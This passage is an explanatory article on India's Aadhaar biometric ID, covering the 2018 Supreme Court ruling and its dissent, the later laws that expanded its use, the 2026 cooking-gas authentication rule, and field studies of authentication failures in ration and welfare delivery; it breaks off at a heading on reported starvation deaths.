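The petitioners argued that Aadhaar would inevitably reject some rightful holders. UIDAI claimed an accuracy of 99.76 percent. The petitioners put the failure rate at 0.232 percent, which they calculated as 2.76 million people. The majority responded that if the court scrapped the project, the other 99.76 percent would suffer and the country would go back to a system full of theft and corruption.

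Both sides probably mistook an enrolment error rate, 0.232 percent, for the failure rate of authentication, the check done at the ration shop. In 2012 UIDAI had published three enrolment error rates that add up to exactly 0.232 percent: 0.14 percent for failures to capture usable biometrics, and 0.057 and 0.035 percent for mistakes in spotting duplicates. For authentication, UIDAI had given the court national failure rates of 6 percent for fingerprints and 8.54 percent for irises, which appear in Chandrachud's dissent. At the 6 percent rate, a fingerprint check was about 25 times as likely to fail as the majority assumed.

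The majority also understood that most benefits required only one verification, a few required one each year, and only fertiliser required one every time. But ration shops in several states were already checking fingerprints at each monthly collection, so a person with worn fingers risked failing the check every month.

The petitioners had submitted field studies of people who lost benefits. The government disputed the studies, and the majority declined to strike down a statute on untested evidence. That is a reasonable rule for a court that does not hear witnesses, but the majority accepted the government's reports on leakage without testing those either.

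On exclusion, the judges wrote that "no person rightfully entitled to the benefits shall be denied" them because of worn fingerprints, age or disability, and suggested that the regulations should provide another means of identification. Section 7 does not say that a failed check ends a person's entitlement, and a UIDAI circular of October 2017 had told agencies how to handle failures. The judges set no deadline or penalty in this passage, whereas in the right-to-food case, which they praised in the same judgment, the court had ordered inspections, reporting and monitoring.

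### What the court upheld, narrowed and struck down

| Matter | What the majority did |
|---|---|
| Welfare under section 7 | Upheld the requirement for schemes that help deprived groups and draw on public funds |
| Government employees' pensions | Excluded them from section 7, because employees have earned them |
| Tax returns and PANs | Upheld the requirement |
| Bank accounts | Struck down the requirement as disproportionate |
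| SIM cards | Struck down the requirement, because no law supported it |
| School admission | Barred schools from requiring Aadhaar |
| School-board and entrance exams | Barred exam bodies from requiring Aadhaar, because no law supported it |
| Children | Required a parent's consent to enrol and allowed exit at 18 |
| Private use under section 57 | Struck down authentication by companies on the basis of a contract |
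| Authentication records | Cut the retention period from five years to six months and struck down the storage of metadata |
| Disclosure ordered by a court | Gave the person concerned a right to be heard |
| Disclosure for national security | Allowed it in principle, but required a more senior official, preferably alongside a judge |
| Enrolments before the 2016 Act | Validated them, but let people who refused consent leave |

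The limit on section 7 mattered because ministries had already applied it to about 139 subsidies, services and benefits, and one notification covered painting and essay competitions for schoolchildren. The majority held that a "benefit" must resemble a subsidy, and said it hoped the government would not "unduly expand" the list.

The government had argued that linking bank accounts to Aadhaar would expose money launderers. The majority objected that the rule treated every account holder as a suspect, and that freezing an unlinked account deprived people of their property. The difference from the tax rule is hard to state precisely, since both rules aimed at hidden money and applied to millions of honest people. But Parliament enacted section 139AA to target duplicate tax numbers, while officials made the banking rule, which covered every account.

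Children received the strongest protection. The majority held that forcing Aadhaar on a child would be disproportionate because a child cannot legally consent. No child should lose a benefit for lack of an Aadhaar number, and schools had to accept other documents. Children could leave the scheme at 18, but according to the headnote in the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), this right is for people who do not intend to use the scheme's benefits, so it is of little use to an 18-year-old who depends on rations.

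### Why a contract was not enough

Section 57 let companies and others use Aadhaar "for any purpose", under a law or a contract. A phone company could therefore write authentication into its terms and say the customer had agreed.

The majority rejected this because the first step of the privacy test requires any limit on privacy to be based on a law, and a contract is not one. Parliament debates a law and courts can review it against the constitution, whereas a company drafts its own contract and can refuse to serve anyone who will not sign. The majority also feared that companies would exploit people's biometric and personal information commercially. It allowed use for other purposes only where a law supported it, and said courts could examine any such law.

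This meant that a customer's consent could not replace legal authority that Parliament had not given. Parliament could still grant that authority later, and it tried to do so in 2019.

The majority trusted consent more for the hundreds of millions of people who had enrolled before there was a statute. The headnote says that UIDAI could cure the problem by asking for their consent afterwards, and that anyone who refused could leave the scheme. It adds that people who need a subsidy "would need Aadhaar in any case". For them, refusing consent meant giving up the subsidy, and the court had been troubled by the same pressure when a company applied it.

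### The dissent

Chandrachud would have struck down the whole Act. He would have barred the government from using the data it had collected, and ordered it to destroy the data after a year unless Parliament passed a new law that met his objections.

He objected first to the government passing the Act as a money bill, relying on the word "only" in the constitution's definition of a money bill. In his reading, section 7 set a condition for receiving benefits and did not itself authorise spending, and much else in the Act, including section 57, also fell outside the definition. He called using this route to bypass the upper house a fraud on the constitution.

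The majority agreed that courts should read the category of money bills strictly, but treated section 7 as the Act's main provision and the rest as incidental to it. This was a fair reading, since the Act's stated purpose was to control how the government hands out public money. Striking down private use under section 57 also removed the clause that was hardest to defend as incidental. But the upper house had already asked for that deletion in 2016, and the 2018 ruling did not give it a binding vote on the Act.

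Chandrachud held that proportionality required the state to prove that nothing less intrusive would work, and that it had not done so. He also criticised the lack of an independent regulator, as UIDAI both ran Aadhaar and policed it. The majority partly agreed and recommended letting individuals file criminal complaints, which only UIDAI could do under the Act.

Supporters of the majority can reply that comparing biometrics can reveal that one person has registered in two states under two names, while a card or photograph cannot. This is a strong argument for taking biometrics at enrolment, but a weaker one for checking them again every time someone collects benefits, since a government could remove duplicates once and then issue cards.

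Chandrachud's third objection was that failed authentication could exclude people from benefits. He cited the government's *Economic Survey* for 2016–17, which estimated authentication failure rates of 49 percent in Jharkhand and 37 percent in Rajasthan, and wrote that people's rights could not depend on algorithms or probabilities. The best reply is that a person who fails a check can still receive rations another way, so a court can order better fallbacks without abolishing the system. Both opinions accept that some checks will fail, but they differ over who should bear the risk that the fallback also fails. A later section examines how often fallbacks failed.

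### The money bill question after 2018

In November 2019 another five-judge bench decided *Rojer Mathew v. South Indian Bank*, a challenge to the Finance Act 2017. The Act had also tied Aadhaar to tax returns, but this dispute concerned its changes to tribunals, the specialised bodies that hear tax, company and other cases. The government had passed the Act as a money bill. The judges observed that the Aadhaar majority had not properly examined the word "only", and they doubted its reasoning. They could not overrule a bench of the same size, so they referred the question to seven judges.

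By then, people who had lost in 2018 were asking the court to review its decision. In January 2021, four of five judges refused, holding that a later judgment casting doubt on an earlier one is not in itself a ground for review. Chandrachud dissented again, arguing that the petitions should stay open until the seven judges had answered, because they might find the 2018 reasoning wrong after the court had already dismissed the petitions.

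The seven judges have still not answered the reference. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy lists November 2020 as the last listing in the reference's early years, and the court listed it again in October 2023 for procedural directions, according to OrissaPOST. In August 2024, The Hindu reported that arguments were expected within weeks. The court scheduled a seven-judge hearing in 2026, but for a sales tax dispute from the 1990s, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Seven-judge Bench to hear arguments from 22 September 2026*.

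The government has continued to use the procedure. In August 2026 Parliament increased the number of Supreme Court judges through a bill certified as a money bill, according to Bar and Bench's *President gives assent to law increasing number of Supreme Court judges*. Patel and Luthra, in *Money bill or constitutional shortcut*, support the increase but question the use of a money bill to make it.

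A ruling against the 2018 majority would give anyone bringing a new challenge to the Aadhaar Act a strong argument, but it would not automatically strike down the Act, since the tribunals case is about a different statute. Parliament could respond by passing the Act again with the upper house's consent.

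## How did Aadhaar requirements grow again after the 2018 judgment?

The 2018 judgment left section 7 in force but stopped companies from using Aadhaar based on a contract alone. In March 2019 the government brought private use back through an ordinance, a temporary law that the executive can make while Parliament is not sitting. That July Parliament replaced it with the Aadhaar and Other Laws (Amendment) Act 2019.

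Aadhaar has spread in two ways since the 2018 judgment. Organisations have gained permission to offer authentication that people may refuse, and ministries have used section 7 of the Aadhaar Act to make Aadhaar a condition of benefits.

### The 2019 Act

The Act deleted section 57 and expanded section 4, which now lets people "voluntarily use" their number to prove who they are. An organisation that wants to authenticate them must meet UIDAI's privacy and security standards. The use must also either be permitted by another act of Parliament or serve a purpose that the central government has prescribed "in the interest of State", a phrase quoted in UIDAI's *Application form guidelines for submission of proposals for use of Aadhaar authentication*.

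In the same Act, Parliament amended the money-laundering and telegraph laws to let banks and phone companies verify customers through Aadhaar. Customers can choose Aadhaar authentication, an offline Aadhaar check, a passport or another document the government recognises. Under the Act, this is "a voluntary choice", and a company may not turn away a customer for lacking an Aadhaar number.

On paper, the new Act answered the court's main objections. It supplied the law that the SIM card rule had lacked and dropped the compulsion that the judges had found disproportionate in the bank rule. But the choice is not always equal. The government said in the Lokniti case that paper checks for a new phone took a day or two, so the right to refuse may be of little use to a customer who needs a working phone the same day.

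Under an exception in section 4, authentication becomes mandatory wherever it is "required by a law made by Parliament", so Parliament can remove the choice for any service by passing another law. The 2019 Act also extended section 7, which had covered benefits paid from central funds, to those paid from state funds.

S.G. Vombatkere, a retired army officer, and Bezwada Wilson, a campaigner for sanitation workers' rights, challenged the Act in the Supreme Court. They argued that it restored the private use of Aadhaar that the judges had just struck down. The government's best answer is that the judges objected to private use based on contract, and the Act gives that use a basis in statute. In November 2019, the court asked the government to respond. The case still appears to be undecided seven years later, and the Act has remained in force.

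### How a "voluntary" use gets approved

In August 2020 the central government first prescribed purposes for Aadhaar authentication in the "interest of State". The Gazette of India's *Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance Rules 2020* (2020) lists three: using digital platforms "to ensure good governance", preventing the waste of welfare benefits, and enabling "innovation and the spread of knowledge". Authentication for any of them "shall be on a voluntary basis". At first, only ministries and government departments could apply to use it.

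The government opened the procedure to private bodies on 31 January 2025. Under the Gazette of India's *Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance (Social Welfare, Innovation, Knowledge) Amendment Rules, 2025*, "any entity" may now seek approval. An application from a company goes through these steps:

1. The company writes a proposal explaining how the use serves one of the listed purposes and why it is in the interest of the state.
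2. It sends the proposal to the central or state ministry that deals with its line of business. A hotel chain, for example, might apply to a tourism ministry.
3. If that ministry agrees, it forwards the proposal to the central government with a recommendation.
4. The central government refers the proposal to UIDAI, which checks it against the listed purposes and the Aadhaar Act.
5. If UIDAI is satisfied, the central government can authorise the ministry to publish the approval.

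A ministry that wants authentication for its own services skips the second and third steps.

The amendment also added a fourth purpose, "promoting ease of living of residents and enabling better access to services for them". In 2020 these words were in the introduction to the list, as a general aim that every approved use had to serve along with good governance, but now that aim is a sufficient purpose by itself. A provider could argue that almost any service that saves customers time promotes ease of living, so the requirement to show a state interest has become the main limit on private use.

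The main arguments for the change are convenience and trust. In its *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025), the Ministry of Electronics & IT said that people would find it easier to use online shops, travel companies, hotels and health services, and that customers and businesses would have "trusted transactions". These benefits are real, since a reliable identity check can protect customers from fake sellers and hotels from guests who give false names. A tourist might also prefer a quick scan to leaving a photocopy of an ID card at the front desk.

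The procedure is also stricter than the old section 57, which let a company write Aadhaar into its terms without asking a ministry. But its main test is whether a proposed use fits a permitted purpose. An applicant doesn't have to show that existing documents work badly or that nothing less intrusive would do. The Supreme Court's majority answered that question of necessity only briefly in 2018. UIDAI also promotes Aadhaar, so it is not a neutral judge of whether a use is needed.

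The main protection comes after approval. UIDAI's *Sample template for a notification pursuant to Rule 5* provides standard wording for the ministry's notice, which repeats that people can refuse without losing the service. The organisation must also obtain consent and tell people about "alternate and viable means of identification".

### What the government has approved

The earliest users were government offices. In June 2023 the central government allowed the Registrar General, whose office oversees the registration of births and deaths, to use Aadhaar authentication (Gazette of India, 2023). A road transport ministry notice in the Gazette of India describes authentication as "on voluntary basis".

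The Ministry of Parliamentary Affairs obtained a much broader approval. Its notice, the Gazette of India's *Addendum Notification* (2026), covers pensions, medical claims, housing, staff training, digital signatures, visitor passes, and attendance for staff and members of Parliament. Anyone who declines authentication can show a tax card (PAN) or a voter identity card instead.

Visitors may have a real choice, since showing a voter card at the gate need not take much longer than a face scan and most adult citizens have one. It is less clear how a clerk would use a PAN card to record attendance every morning. Unless the office keeps a second register, the clerk may find it hard to exercise the right to refuse, and may not want to be the only person asking for a different procedure. In October 2026 the Delhi High Court suspended an order that had made Aadhaar attendance compulsory for public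 prosecutors (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Stays Order Making Aadhaar-Based Biometric Attendance Mandatory*).

### Checks that do not contact UIDAI

The 2019 Act also created a legal basis for offline verification, in which a person presents a QR code or a file that UIDAI has digitally signed. The other party's device can check the signature to confirm that the record is genuine without contacting UIDAI's database. UIDAI issued detailed regulations in 2021.

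Offline checks have privacy advantages. UIDAI does not learn that the check took place, and the Act bars the organisation doing the check from collecting or storing the person's Aadhaar number or biometrics. A signed record can also carry less information than the photocopy of the whole card that many hotels and landlords still ask for.

However, someone with a borrowed phone or a stolen file can pass a signature test. In December 2025, UIDAI amended the regulations to cover its new phone app, which can add a face check to confirm that the person presenting a record is its owner. The face check fixes this weakness, but it also adds biometrics to a kind of check that had worked without them.

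An organisation needs people's consent to verify them offline, but it does not need a ministry to find that its purpose is in the interest of the state. Offline verification can therefore spread much faster than online authentication to everyday situations, such as entering an office building. Visitors there will be able to refuse it only if the guard accepts another document.

### Section 7 after the judgment

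Under Section 7, by contrast, a ministry can make Aadhaar a condition of receiving a benefit. The Supreme Court had hoped that ministries would not expand the 2018 list of about 139 benefits much, but UIDAI now counts more than 3,100 schemes that rely on Aadhaar. The two counts may not be comparable, since a single notice can cover several schemes and the newer count may include more state programmes. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that ministries did not hold back.

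Section 7 lets people who are still waiting for a number use other documents. In August 2022 UIDAI told government bodies in a circular that more than 99 percent of adults already had Aadhaar. It said that anyone who did not should apply, and could then collect benefits by showing the enrolment slip with another document.

### Three years of pressure over cooking gas

Cooking gas was the first big test of Aadhaar in 2013, and in 2026 it was the largest recent case of an optional check becoming a requirement. Households had already linked Aadhaar numbers to their gas accounts, and the government now wanted the account holder to pass a biometric check as well.

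In October 2023 the petroleum ministry told the state-owned oil companies to authenticate customers who received the subsidy through PAHAL, the payment scheme described earlier, and those in Ujjwala, a programme that gives gas connections to poor women. In a later statement, reposted by India Education Diary as *MoPNG issues clarification on Biometric Aadhaar Authentication of LPG Consumers*, the ministry said that more than 55 percent of Ujjwala customers had completed the check and that nobody had lost a service or benefit for not doing so.

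Moneylife's *Aadhaar eKYC for LPG* (2026) reports that in 2024 gas distributors threatened to disconnect customers who refused Aadhaar eKYC, including people who had never applied for a subsidy. The oil company Hindustan Petroleum said in reply to a formal request for information that it had not told distributors to rely only on Aadhaar. Moneylife's account is not neutral, because it campaigns against compulsory Aadhaar and one of its own reporters was among those who refused. However, it quotes the company's reply.

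Then a war in West Asia disrupted gas supplies. In March 2026 the ministry posted that "all domestic LPG consumers", meaning households that use liquefied gas sold in cylinders, "are required" to authenticate. After complaints, it explained that this applied only to customers who had not yet done so. News On AIR's *Govt Clarifies LPG Biometric Aadhaar Authentication Required Only for Unauthenticated Customers* (2026) adds that the ministry regarded the post as encouragement, not a new instruction. Moneylife noted that the explanation barely narrowed the requirement, because people who had already authenticated had nothing left to do.

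By the summer, customers who missed the e-KYC deadline faced a financial penalty. Business Today's *LPG users, here's why you shouldn't miss the August 16 e-KYC deadline* (2026) quotes a message warning that they would be "ineligible for cylinders at domestic rates". The oil companies then extended the deadline by a week because of long queues and the load on their websites, according to The Hitavada's *Final call for LPG e-KYC; Deadline ends today* (2026). On 19 September the ministry announced that the rule would apply nationwide from 1 October.

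### What it costs to say no

By the day of the announcement, 274.3 million active customers, or almost 90 percent, had authenticated, according to IANS's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026). That implies that just over 30 million of about 305 million had not. Some may have refused, while others may have failed the check, missed the messages, or held a second connection they did not want to reveal.

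Customers who decline can still buy gas, but they lose the subsidy and pay the market price. The ministry put the subsidy at about Rs 210 on a standard 14.2-kilogram cylinder in September 2026. A household using 6.27 cylinders a year, the average the national auditor used in 2016, would pay about Rs 1,320 more a year.

Poorer households may lose more. In March 2026 the government was paying Ujjwala customers a separate subsidy of Rs 300 a cylinder, and by August it had cut the qualifying refills from nine a year to four. If that subsidy is still Rs 300 and refusal costs a household both subsidies, it would lose Rs 510 on each of those four cylinders, or Rs 2,040 a year.

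Refusing is also inconvenient. Households that decline get 5 or 10 kilogram cylinders, subject to local supply, instead of the standard size. To buy as much gas as 6.27 standard cylinders hold, they would need about nine 10 kilogram cylinders or 18 of the 5 kilogram size. They also have to register their refusal with the oil company through a website, app, WhatsApp, automated phone line or other channel. A customer without a smartphone may find it easier to let the delivery worker scan a finger than to work out how to refuse.

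The ministry has good reasons for the rule. Restaurants and factories pay more for gas, so people can profit by selling them subsidised household cylinders. The ministry says authentication will expose duplicate and ineligible connections, and that the oil companies are losing money on every subsidised sale. Moneylife accepts that the problem is real, and reports that panic buying raised demand by 15 to 20 percent during the supply crisis. The check is also less burdensome than the monthly fingerprint scans at ration shops. Most customers do it once, and can do it at home, at a distributor's showroom or when a cylinder arrives.

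A single biometric check can reveal that one person holds two connections or that nobody stands behind an account, but it cannot stop a genuine customer from authenticating once and then selling cylinders to a restaurant. To track cylinders, the oil companies also had a one-time code that the customer must give before the delivery worker can record a delivery. According to Moneylife, the ministry had extended this from 50 to 90 percent of customers. The code does not catch duplicate accounts, so it cannot fully replace authentication, but it weakens the claim that biometrics were needed to stop diversion.

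### Is the choice lawful?

Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*, argues that the gas rule leaves little of Aadhaar's voluntary status. Nobody is formally required to authenticate, and a household that pays the market price keeps its supply. A well-off family might decline on principle and barely notice the cost, but the rule is a de facto requirement for any family that would struggle to pay another Rs 210 for each cylinder.

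The rule may still be legal. Under section 7 the government can make Aadhaar a condition of a subsidy, and it has no duty to sell gas below cost to people who decline the condition. It is less clear whether section 7 applies to everyone who buys at the regulated price. In March, Moneylife argued that customers outside Ujjwala and PAHAL received no subsidy, so the government could not require them to authenticate. By September the ministry was saying that the regulated price itself contained an "implicit subsidy". If the courts accept that description, section 7 could cover almost every household that cooks with cylinder gas.

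Petitioners could object that section 7 applies to benefits paid from public funds, whereas the ministry says the oil companies bear the losses. The government might answer that it owns most of these companies and has compensated them for such losses before. Petitioners could also object that the majority in the 2018 judgment upheld section 7 for schemes that help deprived groups, and a price open to about 305 million customers, rich and poor, is not obviously such a scheme.

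Two petitions on the rule are before the Delhi High Court. The earlier one is a general challenge, and judges asked the central government to respond to it the day before the rule took effect (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Seeks Centre's Stand On PIL Challenging Mandatory Aadhaar Authentication*). Pulkit Luthra, a lawyer with a visual disability, filed the other. According to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026), Luthra argues that the authentication process includes an iris scan, which causes serious difficulty for blind and partially sighted people. On 14 October the court gave the government, the gas regulator and the oil companies two weeks to reply. The attorney general defended the rule as preventing misuse of the subsidy, but promised that it would take account of disabled people. Neither petition appears to have led to a ruling so far.

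Luthra's case differs from that of someone who objects to biometrics, but customers who have not authenticated cannot get the subsidised price until they do, whether they refused the check or could not complete it. Face authentication on a phone may help someone whose fingerprints are worn, but it can be difficult for a blind person who cannot see whether their face is in view of the camera. In a separate case on 16 November, the Supreme Court threatened the government and UIDAI with contempt proceedings unless they provided a detailed plan and timetable for making face authentication usable without help. *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that the applicant, the lawyer Amar Jain, told the judges that earlier court directions had produced no workable solution.

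### New rules on alternative documents

On the day the High Court heard Luthra's petition, the Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment published new rules on identity checks for its benefits. The ministry runs programmes for Dalits, old people and disabled people, among others. According to Amar Ujala (2026), another Hindi newspaper, the rules allow alternative documents for people who have no Aadhaar number and set out a procedure for when a biometric check fails. Their stated aim is to keep eligible people from losing benefits.

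This could matter a great deal to an old person with worn fingerprints, if the official at the counter knows and follows the procedure. It also turns a general promise into a rule that claimants can cite. But the rules come from one ministry, so they do not help gas customers, who deal with the petroleum ministry.

The protections that Amar Ujala describes cover people who lack a number or cannot pass the check, but do not include a right to refuse. If the October rules keep the usual condition that a person must first apply for a number, the alternative documents will help people only while they wait to enrol.

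## What happens to people when a biometric check fails?

A failed check does the most harm at the ration shop, because people must go there every month for food. The National Food Security Act entitles low-income households to 5 kilograms of subsidised grain per person a month, according to Scroll. The grain has been free since January 2023. In most shops, a household member must pass a biometric check before the licensed dealer hands it over.

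### One trip to the ration shop

A hypothetical customer, an elderly woman, shares a ration card with her son. Before she leaves home, somebody must have linked that card to Aadhaar. In July 2026 the government said that 99.7 percent of ration cards were linked, according to Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*. That figure excludes households whose cards officials have cancelled, so cancelling an unlinked card raises it. A linked card can also list people who still have to register. Coimbatore's district administration gave everyone named on a card until July 31 that year to record their fingerprints, and the Tamil newspaper Dinamalar (2026) reported that shop staff were struggling to manage the work.

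The dealer at the shop needs a working point-of-sale device. The government says 99.8 percent of shops have one, but devices break down and need repair. In late August, the Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) reported that Rajasthan's maintenance contract would end on 4 September and that pre-election restrictions had delayed the tender for a new one. The paper said this put wheat for 43.4 million people at risk.

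The device sends the fingerprint to UIDAI, so it needs a network connection. The Wire's *Is Jharkhand Really Showing the Aadhaar Way to Success in New India* describes old people making several trips to withdraw a pension because the connection or the fingerprint check failed. Some ration shops in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, have used an offline mode instead. The Wire found that this worked much like the old paper register, except that people without Aadhaar could not get rations.

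If the connection holds, the woman's fingerprint has to match. When it doesn't, some shops can scan her eye. Punjabi Jagran (2026) reported in June that the food department had introduced iris scans at all 471 ration depots in one district, mainly for old people and labourers with worn fingerprints. But anyone who had received an artificial lens since enrolling had to update their Aadhaar record before they could collect grain. Surgeons implant these lenses to treat cataracts, which are common in old age, so iris scans may fail for some of the people they were meant to help.

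If a woman's fingerprint check fails, another member of her household, such as her son, may authenticate instead. This doesn't help if he is working in another state, and a woman who lives alone has nobody to send.

When fingerprint and iris checks both fail, the remaining option is a fallback without biometrics. In October 2026, officials in Kushinagar, a district in Uttar Pradesh, told dealers to send a one-time password to the phones of old people in this situation. Jagran reports that a single subdivision of the district has 184 ration shops and about 85,500 ration cards. The fallback works only if a cardholder has a phone, the number is on record and the dealer follows the instruction. UIDAI had told agencies in October 2017 how to handle failed checks, yet the district still had to issue this order nine years later.

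The dealer may also have a reason not to offer the fallback. If the government sends the shop a full quota regardless of how much it hands out, the dealer can sell unclaimed grain privately. A customer who is told that the biometric check failed has no easy way to confirm it.

Small risks of failure add up when collecting grain depends on several steps. Suppose there are five steps, each succeeds 98 percent of the time, and the failures are independent. All five would succeed about 90.4 percent of the time (0.98⁵), so nearly one trip in ten would end without grain unless a fallback worked.

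### What the national auditor found

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India audited UIDAI's work from 2014–15 to 2018–19 in *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021), which was presented to Parliament in April 2022. UIDAI told the auditors that 70 to 72 percent of fingerprint transactions had succeeded in 2016–17 and 74 to 76 percent in 2019–20, so about one in four still failed. The auditors added that UIDAI had given them no basis for the claimed improvement.

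These are rates per transaction. Somebody who fails twice and then passes adds two failures and one success, so a 25 percent failure rate does not mean that a quarter of people went without service. This may partly explain why UIDAI gave the Supreme Court a much lower failure rate of 6 percent. Neither figure shows how many people never got through, which is what we most need to know.

UIDAI told the auditors that it had not analysed failures by state because it does not receive the location of a check. Its policy of keeping few records therefore hid where the system worked badly. UIDAI also said it could not determine whether a given failure came from a poor enrolment record, a badly placed finger, a mistyped number or a faulty device.

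Some of the poor records date from enrolment. After four failed attempts to capture someone's biometrics, an operator could accept a low-quality scan through a procedure called "forced capture". This allowed people with worn fingers to enrol when they would otherwise have been turned away, but their records were more likely to fail later.

Residents whose biometric checks failed then had to pay to update their biometrics. In 2018–19 UIDAI completed 30.4 million biometric updates, and 22.3 million of them, or 73 percent, were "voluntary" updates that carried a fee. Some of these followed an accident or illness, but the auditors took the high number as a sign of widespread authentication failure. They asked UIDAI to review the fee, since residents were not to blame for bad scans, and to start analysing failed checks. UIDAI agreed to the recommendations.

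The strongest argument for collecting biometrics is that they can be searched for duplicates, but the audit also found weaknesses in that search. By November 2019 UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 duplicate numbers. This is a tiny share of more than a billion, but the auditors also found cases in which different residents had received numbers based on the same biometric data.

### Why retries help less than they seem to

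UIDAI pointed out that a check may fail at first and succeed on a later attempt. This is less reassuring if checks repeatedly fail for the same people than if failures are spread evenly.

In a hypothetical state, 5 million households collect rations, and each gets three tries at the biometric check. If every household has the same 2 percent chance of failing each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of failing all three is 0.02³, or 8 in a million, so only about 40 households would go home without grain.

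If the overall failure rate stays at 2 percent but 1 percent of households, or 50,000, have fingerprints that fail 90 percent of the time, everyone else fails about 1.1 percent of the time. Each of the 50,000 has a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of failing three times in a row, so about 36,000 of them would go without grain. Only about seven of the other 4.95 million households would.

The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but the second excludes about 900 times as many households. Most of those households fail again the next month. Over a year, each of the 50,000 would miss nearly nine monthly rations unless another family member could authenticate or the dealer offered another method.

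Someone who fails a fingerprint check because of worn ridges is likely to fail again, because the ridges do not grow back between attempts. In July 2026 the Marathi newspaper Deshonnati (2026) described Ganpat Ramchandra Shrimangale, a 70-year-old man in Maharashtra who faced a biometric check for his welfare payment. Retrying a fingerprint scan could not help him because he had lost his fingers to leprosy.

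### The Jharkhand studies

Much of the evidence on how these failures affect rations comes from Jharkhand, where the government began making fingerprint checks compulsory in ration shops in 2016. According to Scroll, the economist Jean Drèze analysed official data for Ranchi district and found that cardholders then received only 49 percent of their entitlement. That figure is alarming but hard to interpret, because official records may miss grain that dealers handed over without using the fingerprint machine. The Wire's *Aadhaar Based PDS Means Denial of Rations for Many, Jharkhand Study Shows* reported that machines were failing to recognise many people's fingerprints.

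In June 2017, Jean Drèze, Nazar Khalid, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi surveyed about 900 households in 32 villages for *Aadhaar and Food Security in Jharkhand* (2017). Where fingerprint checks were compulsory, about 20 percent of households had received no grain in the previous month, compared with about 4 percent in villages where shops worked offline. The villages were not randomly assigned to the two systems, and shops tended to work offline where connections were poor, so some of the difference could have had other causes.

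Three of the economists later called the reform "pain without gain" in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*. They argued that the checks had done little to reduce leakage, partly because identity fraud had not been a serious problem. A dealer can still scan a real customer's finger, hand over 4 kilograms and record 5. Widows, old people and manual workers suffered much of the harm.

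*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a large randomised trial that reached a similar conclusion about authentication by itself. The state randomised the order in which 132 subdistricts, with about 15 million beneficiaries, introduced the checks. In early 2017 the researchers compared subdistricts that already had the checks with those that did not yet have them. Authentication had not reduced leakage, and it had slightly raised the average household's cost of collecting rations. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number before the reform received about 10 percent less.

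In July 2017 the state added another reform, called reconciliation, which worked as follows:

1. Until then, the state had sent each shop its full quota every month, whatever the dealer had sold.
2. Officials now used the devices' sales records to calculate how much grain a dealer should still have in stock.
3. They subtracted that amount from the next shipment.
4. A dealer who had already sold the leftover grain on the black market could no longer count on the state to replace it.

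This greatly reduced leakage, but dealers passed part of the shortage on to their customers. Roughly a fifth to a third of the fall in the value of grain the state shipped came out of household rations, and the rest was reduced leakage. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

The evidence on reconciliation is weaker than the evidence on authentication because the state did not randomise reconciliation, so the researchers had to compare shops before and after the change. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi disputed the researchers' method and interpretation. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by Muralidharan and his co-authors, defended both. Both sides agreed that authentication alone had caused hardship without any benefit.

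Reconciliation may not need biometrics. The best argument for authenticating every transaction is that reconciliation depends on honest transaction records, and a dealer who can enter fictitious transactions can hide missing stock. But a smart card or a one-time password would also make fictitious entries harder, and neither depends on whether a labourer's fingerprints can be read.

### Why Andhra Pradesh did better

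The same three economists had earlier found large benefits from biometrics. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar 2016) studied the smartcards that Andhra Pradesh used to pay pensions and rural jobs scheme wages. The state randomised the rollout across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people, converting 112 early and the other 45 over two years later. The researchers sampled almost 8,800 households for the final survey.

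Workers in the early subdistricts spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment, and the money reached them about six to ten days sooner. Their households earned 24 percent more from the scheme, although the government spent no more on it. Wage leakage fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41 percent, and pension leakage by 2.8 points, or 47 percent. The researchers valued the reduction in wage leakage at $38.5 million a year, more than nine times what the new payment system cost. About 90 percent of people who had used the cards preferred them to the old system.

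The share of households reporting work in the jobs scheme rose by 7.1 percentage points, apparently because officials found it harder to bill for work that was never done and arranged real work instead. The researchers also found no sign that poor or vulnerable groups did worse, but they looked at averages and the spread of outcomes across households, which does not rule out losses for some individuals.

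Several differences in design help to explain the contrast with Jharkhand.

| | Andhra Pradesh smartcards | Jharkhand rations |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Cash wages and pensions | Subsidised grain |
| Fingerprint record | Usually on the card itself | In UIDAI's central database |
| People without a card or linked number | Collected cash against a paper list | Could lose their ration |
| Who handed over the benefit | New agents based in the village | The existing ration dealers |
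| Who gained from lower leakage | Mostly workers and pensioners | Mostly the government |

The paper list was probably the most important difference for exclusion. After two years, only about half of payments in the converted subdistricts used smartcards, and everyone else could still collect cash with the old forms of identification. The state therefore reduced fraud substantially without ending manual payments. Officials could still draw money for invented workers on the paper list, but the Andhra Pradesh figures already include whatever they stole that way.

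Besides introducing biometrics, the programme moved payments from post offices to agents in the village, usually women who lived there. In villages that switched, people with and without cards got their money equally fast, which suggests that the new agents sped up payments. But the amount received rose only for people with cards. Muralidharan and colleagues concluded that biometrics were key to reducing fraud, although the comparison between people with and without cards was not randomised.

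The type of fraud mattered too. In the jobs scheme, officials often claimed wages in the names of people who received nothing. A fingerprint check blocks that directly, but it does much less against a dealer who gives short weight. The two trials are therefore consistent. A biometric check can help a great deal where impersonation is the main problem and people have another way to get paid, and neither condition held in Jharkhand. In a later comparison of their two studies, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar made building in safeguards the first of their five recommendations.

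### The reported starvation deaths

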